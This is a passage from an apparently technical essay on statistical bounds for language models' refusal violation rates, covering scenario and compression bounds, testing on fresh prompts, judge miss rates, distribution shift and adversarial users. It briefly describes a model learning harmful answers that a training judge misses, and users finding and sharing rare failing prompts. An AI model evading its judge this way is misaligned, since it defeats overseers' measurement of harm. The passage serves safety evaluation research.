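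The scenario approach from robust control gives sharper bounds for convex problems. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, trace it to papers by Calafiore and Campi from 2005 and 2006. The engineer draws N random cases, imposes the constraint on each, and solves the resulting problem. Suppose we want the largest θ that satisfies θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. Training sets θ to the smallest x in the sample. A new x breaks the limit only if it is smaller than all N earlier ones, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1).

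The bound is so good because one sample determines the answer and the others could be deleted. In a convex problem with n unknowns, at most n samples matter in this way. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives the standard sample size:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n).

The violation rate is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − β. For ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, a controller with 10 unknowns needs about 4,800 samples. At the same ε and β, fine-tuning all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model would need 1.4 trillion samples, and fine-tuning 40 million LoRA weights would need 8 billion. Even with that many samples, the guarantee would not apply, because the network's constraints are not convex.

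A model with a small violation rate can also be far from one that is safe in every case. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the same θ ≤ x example. If x can be arbitrarily close to 0, only θ ≤ 0 is always safe. Training on N evenly spread samples gives a θ of about 1/N. But if small values of x are so rare that the chance of a sample falling below x is about e^(−1/x), θ is about 0.14 after a thousand samples and still about 0.07 after a million. The paper's remedy is to cap each example's multiplier. This is equivalent to allowing violations at a fixed penalty per unit, so the limit is no longer hard for the rare cases that matter most.

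Newer bounds count the training examples that determine the model instead of counting its weights. Let k be the number of those examples plus any others on which the model fails. With N = 12,000 safety prompts and k = 120, a formula by Campi and Garatti gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the violation rate for new prompts, with 95% confidence, for a network of any size. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) improves the bound's convergence rate, proving that a margin of order 1/√N above k/N is enough.

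Ordinary training uses every example, so k would equal N and the bound would be useless. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) describes Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that avoids this by training only on selected examples. It repeatedly adds the examples with the highest losses and stops once the model does well enough on the rest. ADMM could in principle do the training in each round. It is an open question whether a hundred or so prompts would be enough to protect a language model's refusals.

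Other researchers derive bounds on a model's error from how far they can compress it. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports informative bounds of this type for compressed models with up to 70 billion weights, but they apply to text prediction, not refusals.

### Testing the finished model on fresh prompts

A developer can avoid all these assumptions about the model by testing it after training. If its violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p for which this chance is 5%:

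p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Fresh prompts, no violations | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 57 in 10,000 | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test of this size is informative about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass with no violations only 0.5% of the time. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails half as often would pass 77% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes the two.

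The developer must also sample answers the same way the deployed model will. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to a single prompt. They found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where sampling is more random.

Training prompts do not count towards n, because the formula assumes the model was fixed before anyone drew the prompts. The memorising model described above would have zero violations on 10,000 training prompts and fail on all others.

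Using the same test set repeatedly causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose a developer tests ADMM's feasible copy after each of 128 projections and releases the first one with no violations. A copy with a violation rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing, and testing 128 copies makes a chance pass more likely. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can divide the permitted 5% error by 128, which raises the bound on the violation rate to 7.8 in 10,000. This correction works only if the test results do not influence training. If the developer uses the failures to repair the model, the test prompts become training prompts, and the next version needs new test prompts.

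### When the judge makes mistakes

Another language model or a classifier usually flags the answers that are violations. If it misses one violation in ten, the test detects violations at a rate of 0.9p. The bound of 3 in 10,000 then applies to 0.9p, so the true rate p can be as high as 3.3 in 10,000, or about 330 violations in a million uses.

The judge's miss rate is also an estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring it on answers that people have also labelled. If the judge catches 90 of 100 known violations, its true detection rate could be as low as 84% at 95% confidence. Using 84% raises the bound on the violation rate to 3.6 in 10,000, and the overall confidence falls to 90% because either estimate can be wrong.

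A judge's error rates can also differ between models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one model's calibration to another without justification. This is a particular concern if the same judge scored answers during training, since the model may have learned to give harmful answers that the judge misses. If the judge catches only 10% of this model's violations, the bound is 30 in 10,000. A test with no detected violations gives the developer no examples for measuring the miss rate, so people would have to read a sample of the answers that the judge passed.

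### Changed and hostile prompts

The bound also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model fails on 3% of prompts in one language and on none in other languages. If that language makes up 1% of test prompts but 20% of deployment prompts, the overall violation rate is 3 in 10,000 on the test and 60 in 10,000 in deployment.

Users who search for bad prompts deliberately change the distribution of prompts. If one random prompt in 100,000 causes a failure, a test with 10,000 prompts finds none 90% of the time. A user who discovers such a prompt can send it repeatedly and share it, and the violation rate for those who use it may be close to 100%. Users can also repeat a prompt that rarely fails. If it produces a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

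In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. They can therefore forecast failures even when none occurred in testing. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, and the misuse tests simulated attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

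Developers can instead hire their own attackers. In an example by Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 passed test prompts would give about a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence. These rates are hard to know for a real attack, and a future attacker may try a different one.

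A certificate, like those for the small networks above, covers every input in its stated range, including any an attacker picks, and doesn't need a sample or a judge. Nazeri and colleagues think existing verification methods can't readily be applied to language models, because the inputs and outputs are so large and the answers are random. For a given prompt, they can prove a lower bound on the chance of harm by adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find, as long as the judge has labelled those answers correctly. This bound can prove that a model breaks a limit on that prompt, but it can't prove that the model meets the limit.
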